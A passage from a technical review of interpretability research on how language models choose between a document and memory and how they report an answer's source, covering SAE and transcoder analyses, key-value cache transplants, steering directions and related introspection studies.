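To examine the MLP layers, the researchers used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. Ablating the MLP in layer 45 had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. No single attention head was critical. They then found features, mostly in MLP layers near layer 45, that normally promote the answer "No" and become less active when something has been injected. Resetting these features to their values from runs without an injection lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their values from injected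 runs into ordinary ones made the model report an injection up to 25.1% of the time.

The features that suppress this "No" are far more numerous. Hundreds of thousands of earlier features met the researchers' criteria for weak evidence, and many were specific to one concept. Removing the highest-ranked features reduced detection only modestly, so detection seems to depend on many weak signals that converge on a smaller group of MLP features.

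The choice between context and memory could work in a similar way, with many features for relevance, familiarity and authority affecting a few later ones. A search that tests one early feature at a time would then find little. But an injected vector is an artificial disturbance, and there is no comparable evidence yet that source choice depends on many early features acting together.

### Baselines, missing features and the error term

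The main practical objection to SAEs is that simpler methods often work better. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering language models, simple baselines outperformed SAEs. SpARE's results partly counter this objection. They suggest that choosing features carefully and adjusting the edit to each prompt can beat a plain mean difference, but the comparison doesn't show how much the features themselves contributed.

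Makelov and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". They built a dictionary from labelled prompts by subtracting the overall average activation from the average for each name and each word order. Edits made with some SAEs trained on prompts from the task were about as effective as edits made with this dictionary. SAEs don't need the labels in advance, which matters most when researchers suspect that an unknown property of the prompt is confounded with the source.

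SAEs can also split a concept wrongly or miss it. Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs favour features with large activations and tend to split what seems to be one concept into many. A source signal could become separate features for cities, people and dates, each too weak to stand out. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), SAEs trained without labels matched known concepts, such as the word "actor" as the subject of a sentence, less well than SAEs trained with labels. Testing groups of features, as SpARE does, helps with splitting but can't recover a feature the SAE never learned.

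Anything the SAE didn't learn remains in the error term, which can have a large effect. SpARE's accuracy was almost zero when the researchers passed edited activations through the SAE's reconstruction. Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual-stream errors also severely disrupted Pythia-70M, though removing errors at the MLP and attention outputs did less damage. This is one reason to prefer an SAE trained on MLP outputs for studying MLP layers.

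In the informal replication on Gemma 2 2B, removing the residual-stream errors destroyed the model's performance, but restoring a narrow group of features in later middle layers repaired it completely. The errors may therefore contain intermediate results that later SAEs represent as ordinary features.

Makelov and colleagues provide a direct way to check. They replace an activation with its average over all prompts plus its own error,

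$$h' = \mathbb E[h] + \epsilon(h),$$

which removes what the features say about the particular prompt and keeps what they miss. On conflict prompts, the average should cover equal numbers of context and memory runs. If the model still chose the same source after this edit, either the error term would carry the information or the model would be getting it from another position or layer. Replacing the whole activation with the average would distinguish the two, because the choice should then change only if the information was in the activation.

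## How a model reports the source of an answer it has given

When a user asks a model where its answer "Paris" came from, the source report can be wrong, just as a citation can. Afendulev and colleagues investigated how models produce these reports, and considered three explanations:

- **Re-reading.** The model checks the document again when it gets the source question. Changing the document after the answer should then change the report.
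- **Judging.** The model checks whether the answer agrees with its own knowledge. It should then report "knowledge" for "Paris" and "context" for "Tokyo", whichever document it read.
- **Reading a trace.** Answering leaves information about the source in the key-value cache of the question and answer, and the model uses it later. Moving that cache to another run should then move the report with it.

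The unedited runs are evidence against judging as a full explanation. In the France example, the models gave the same answer, "Paris", but reported its source differently depending on the document. Either re-reading or a trace would produce this pattern, so an intervention is needed to tell them apart.

The experiments started from 155 candidate facts in eight relations, such as capitals, chemical symbols and authors. Each fact had seven one-sentence documents: one true statement, two false ones, two about other subjects and two neutral sentences such as "Snow melted slowly on the hills." All seven had the same length, so cache entries could be moved between runs. The models were OLMo-3-7B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B.

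Afendulev and colleagues edited the cache after the model had answered and before it received the source question. They either deleted the document's entries or replaced the keys and values of one stretch of text with those from another run on the same fact. The model did not recompute the other entries. They treated the word to which the model gave the higher probability, "context" or "knowledge", as its report. This word matched the model's freely written reply in at least 99.6% of cases.

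### Changing the document after the answer

When the document said "Tokyo" and the model had answered "Tokyo", deleting the document or replacing it with an irrelevant one never changed the reported source from "context". When the model had answered "Paris" from memory, inserting a document that named Paris never changed the reported source from "knowledge". Both results held for all four models. The models could quote the replacement document in every eligible run, so they had access to the edited text.

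Deletion alone would have been weaker evidence, because Qwen3-32B could reconstruct the deleted document from its own answer in 26.2% of cases. The results also held on Wikipedia paragraphs adapted from the DynamicQA question set. The edits left between 98.4% and 100% of "context" reports unchanged, and inserting a document that answered the question never produced a "context" report.

Re-reading therefore does not fully explain the model's report. The original document could still affect the report indirectly, because the model had computed the cache of the question and answer while that document was in the prompt.

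### Transplanting the question and answer

The next experiment left the document unchanged and replaced the cache of the question and answer with the cache from another run, which had to contain the same question and answer tokens. Suppose the first run contains the sentence about snow, and the model answers "Paris" and would report "knowledge". The second run has a document that names Paris, and the model also answers "Paris" but reports "context". When the first run receives the second run's question-and-answer cache, the model reports "context", although the first run's document doesn't mention France.

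Every eligible report followed the transplanted cache, in both directions and on all four models. Transplants between runs with the same kind of document changed no reports. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, 97.2% to 100% of reports followed the transplant. The transplant doesn't change the visible text or the weights, so re-reading the text and judging the answer can't explain the changed reports, even together, unless they also depend on the transplanted state.

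Most of the effect came from the question. On three of the models, transplanting only the question's cache changed 75% to 100% of reports, while transplanting only the answer's cache changed 0% to 3%. On OLMo-3.1-32B, however, transplanting only the question's cache from a run with a supporting document into a run with an irrelevant one changed 30% of reports to "context". Transplanting only the answer's cache changed none, but transplanting both changed all reports.

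In these experiments, the "question" is everything in the prompt after the document. This includes the last prompt token, where the model selects the first word of its answer and where many of the probes and interventions described earlier were applied. Afendulev and colleagues edited the whole question at once, so it's unclear how much of the effect comes from that token.

Keys and values also had different effects. In question-only transplants on the two smaller models, transplanting the values alone created a "context" report in 97% to 100% of cases but removed one in at most 6%. Removing one reliably required transplanting both keys and values.

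### Steering the report

To find a simpler signal within the cache, Afendulev and colleagues subtracted the average values for irrelevant documents from those for supporting documents. For layer $\ell$ and span $s$ (the question or the answer), the direction and the edit are

$$d_\ell^{\,s} = \operatorname{mean}_i\left(\bar V_{\ell,i}^{\,\text{supporting},s} - \bar V_{\ell,i}^{\,\text{irrelevant},s}\right), \qquad V' = V \pm \alpha\, d_\ell^{\,s},$$

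where $\bar V$ is the average over the tokens of the span. They fitted the directions on some relations and tested them on others, using only the two smaller models. The table gives the share of reports that changed.

| Document and intended report | Model | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, to "context" | OLMo-3-7B | 42.6% | 100% | 100% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 4.9% | 100% | 100% |
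| Neutral, to "context" | OLMo-3-7B | 12.8% | 88.5% | 100% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 2.4% | 100% |
| False, to "knowledge" | OLMo-3-7B | 0% | 60.5% | 100% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 12.5% | 100% | 100% |
| True, to "knowledge" | OLMo-3-7B | 0% | 46.6% | 98.9% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 96.6% | 100% |

Random directions of the same length changed at most 1.1% of reports at these strengths. The models could still read the conversation after the edit. With false documents and $\alpha = 3$, both models repeated their answer, quoted the document and found the false value in it every time. A model could therefore quote the sentence containing "Tokyo" and still attribute its answer "Tokyo" to its own knowledge.

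At the natural strength, $\alpha = 1$, most reports stayed the same, so steering alone doesn't show that natural variation along the directions controls the report.

### Restoring and copying single components

Afendulev and colleagues tested natural variation by combining the transplant with an interchange. They transplanted the donor's cache, then restored the recipient's component along each fitted direction. If the fitted directions carry the effect, the report should no longer follow the donor. They also ran the opposite test, keeping the recipient's cache and copying only the donor's components along the fitted directions.

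Adding vectors to the keys had changed reports even when the directions were random. Afendulev and colleagues therefore rotated each key instead, keeping its length the same, until it had the desired component.

The control used directions perpendicular to the fitted ones. Each fitted direction was matched with enough of these to account for at least as much of the squared difference between donor and recipient on the fitting data as that direction did. This is a much harder test than comparing against a random direction.

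| Edit to the recipient's question and answer | OLMo-3-7B reports changed | Qwen3-8B reports changed |
|---|---|---|
| Full transplant | 100% | 100% |
| Full transplant, then restore the recipient's fitted components | 1.1% | 0% |
| Full transplant, then restore the control components | 100% | 94.7% |
| Copy only the donor's fitted components | 97.9% | 100% |
| Copy only the donor's control components | 0% | 2.6% |

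The fitted components account for nearly all of the transplant's effect. On held-out relations, they contained only 12% to 16% of the squared difference in values between the runs and 25% to 36% of the squared difference in keys. On Qwen, the control directions contained more of both differences but had almost no effect.

Both keys and values were necessary here too. Restoring only the value components after a full transplant left half of OLMo's reports and about a third of Qwen's still following the donor.

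Copying the donor's value components without its keys made the model report "context" in every case, whereas steering the values of irrelevant-document runs with $\alpha = 1$ did so in 42.6% of cases on OLMo and 4.9% on Qwen. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of runs. Steering may be less effective because it adds the same averaged vector to every token in a span, while copying gives each token its own natural value.

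### Why mean differences worked

The earlier examples showed how a single mean direction can miss a causal signal. Afendulev and colleagues instead fitted a direction for each layer and each span, on keys as well as values, and on Qwen they fitted the keys of each of the eight key-value heads separately. This gave 124 directions on OLMo and 630 on Qwen, excluding the bottom layer, where the runs don't differ. The directions could therefore differ between layers and spans without cancelling each other in one average.

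The paired runs were also unusually well matched. Both runs in a pair had the same question and documents of the same length. The pairs used to fit the answer directions also had the same answer, so those directions couldn't contain the difference between answers such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". Directions fitted on some relations worked on others, so the effect must have had mostly the same sign across relations.

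The task was probably easier than predicting or controlling source use in general, because the report had only two possible values and the component tests used the same comparison of supporting and irrelevant documents as the fitting data. The result shows that averages can isolate a causal signal under these conditions, but not that one average over mixed questions, layers and tokens would do so.

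### Applying the same directions during the answer

In the experiments described so far, the model had finished its answer before any edit. Afendulev and colleagues also applied the value directions while the model processed the question and wrote its answer, with $\alpha = 2$. They always steered against the prompt, towards memory when it contained an instruction to follow the document and towards the document when it contained a warning that the document might be wrong.

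| Steered towards | Model | Switched source, fitted directions | Switched source, random directions | Gave neither answer, fitted directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | OLMo-3-7B | 70.9% | 1.6% | 9.3% |
| Memory | Qwen3-8B | 51.2% | 4.1% | 1.2% |
| Document | OLMo-3-7B | 85.3% | 23.6% | 0% |
| Document | Qwen3-8B | 72.8% | 3.2% | 0% |

The directions therefore affect which source the model uses as well as which one it reports, though the effect on the answer is weaker. Nearly a quarter of OLMo's answers switched to the document when the researchers added random vectors of the same length, but the fitted directions switched 3.6 times as many. The random vectors may have weakened the effect of the instruction to doubt the document, so that the model copied from it. Farahani and colleagues also found copying easier to induce than recall, though they used other models and directions.

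Steering the cached values is not always the best way to change the answer. On Qwen, steering the residual stream at one layer, with a separately fitted mean difference, worked better (75.6% towards memory and 98% towards the document), but on OLMo it worked less well (16.3% and 52.3%).

### Availability or use

The trace might record which source the model used, or only that the document contains a relevant answer. The effect on answers is consistent with both, because the second kind of signal could also lead the model to copy from the document and later to report "context". These directions come from comparing supporting documents with irrelevant ones, and that comparison can't distinguish between the document containing an answer and the model using it.

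The fixed-document contrast, which changes the instruction instead of the document, was meant to separate the two. Afendulev and colleagues compared the direction from this contrast with the original direction by editing only the answer's values at $\alpha = 3$.

| Document and intended report | OLMo-3-7B, original direction | OLMo-3-7B, fixed document | Qwen3-8B, original direction | Qwen3-8B, fixed document |
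|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, to "knowledge" | 37.5% | 30.7% | 23.9% | 77.3% |
| False, to "knowledge" | 72.1% | 72.1% | 85.2% | 100% |
| Irrelevant, to "context" | 67.2% | 37.7% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Neutral, to "context" | 62.8% | 23.1% | 0% | 0% |

The two directions had an average cosine of about 0.57, so they overlap but are not the same. A direction fitted with the document held fixed can change the report, so the effect doesn't require a comparison between different documents. But this direction doesn't isolate source use, because changing the instruction also changes the answer from "Tokyo", which the document supports, to "Paris", which it doesn't. The edits may also differ in size, which makes the percentages hard to compare.

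A better test would keep a supporting document in the prompt but stop the answer from depending on it. For example, a researcher could block attention from the last prompt token and the answer tokens to the document's "Paris", then check that the model still answers "Paris" under the same block when the document names another city. If the model then reported "context", the trace would probably record that the document contained the answer. If it reported "knowledge", that would be evidence that the trace records whether the model used the document, although the block might also hide the document's relevance.

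### Planted words and other reports

In an earlier experiment, Lindsey (2025, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*) changed a model's report about whether it had intended to say a word. He gave Claude models a sentence and asked which word came to mind, then filled in the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident.

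Lindsey then added a vector for "bread" to the residual stream at the tokens of the sentence, before the planted word. Claude Opus 4.1 tended to accept the word as its own and sometimes invented a reason for having said it. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the effect was strongest slightly past the middle layer. Lindsey used vectors for other words as a control for the edit itself. Adding the "bread" vector only after the planted word didn't have a similar effect.

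Both experiments show that a model's account of its answer can depend on activations from before the model was asked to give one. The main difference is that Lindsey inserted an artificial vector, while Afendulev and colleagues moved states that the models had computed themselves. Lindsey's edit also came before the planted word, so it could change how the model processed that word, whereas the cache transplants came after the answer was complete.

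The trace a model uses to report the source of its answer need not be a finished judgment about that source. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B to "think of a food" and started its reply with "Haggis is". The model could usually report that someone else had written the beginning of its reply. Replacing the cache of the user's request with the cache of a request to describe haggis made this report less likely. Across five topics, its probability fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth.

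The replacement worked even after the reply was complete. Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores its intended topic at the user's tokens and compares it with the reply only when it has to report. A model could report a source in a similar way, by comparing the cached question with the answer. However, the source directions worked on new relations, so the trace is probably more abstract than a stored word like "Paris". For example, it might indicate that the document had answered the question, and the model might choose the label later.

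Stated confidence seems closer to a judgement the model has already stored. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B gathers information about confidence from its answer, stores it at the newline that follows, and retrieves it when it has to state its confidence. When they swapped the activations at that newline between high- and low-confidence answers, the stated confidence moved towards that of the answer the new activation came from. Swaps between answers with similar confidence controlled for the disturbance caused by swapping itself.

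### Limits of the evidence

Because Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs with the expected answer and report, the flip rates don't measure how often models report their sources correctly. The mechanism may also differ in the excluded runs. The steering and component tests cover only the two smaller models. The researchers haven't checked whether the models can still repeat the answer and quote the document after the joint edits to key and value components.

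All the reports are responses to one wording of the source question, and related work suggests that wording can matter a lot. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a concept vector while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first turn of a conversation, removed it, and then asked whether someone had injected a concept. The probability of "yes" rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt also explained how a model could access earlier states, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the same explanation lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

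A correct source report also doesn't establish introspection. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues reported in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) that models could often predict, from examples, how strongly their activations represented a remembered answer or a contradicting one. For *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel then trained simple classifiers on the initial embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifiers had accuracies of 0.50 to 0.57 over three classes and the models 0.42 to 0.54, so the task didn't require access to internal states.

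The unedited source reports have the same weakness, since anyone could predict them by checking whether the document contains the answer. The transplants avoid it because they change the report without changing the visible text. But Singh and colleagues also require evidence that a model represents something about its own representations, and a simple signal in the cache could control the report without any such representation.

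Nobody has identified which attention heads write the trace or which ones read it when the model is asked for its source. The cache stores keys and values separately for each key-value head, so a researcher could transplant one head's entries at a time and then test groups of heads. Blocking attention from the source question to the earlier question and answer, one head at a time, could reveal which heads read the trace. Kumaran and colleagues used attention blocking to track confidence between token positions, but there is no comparable map for source reports.
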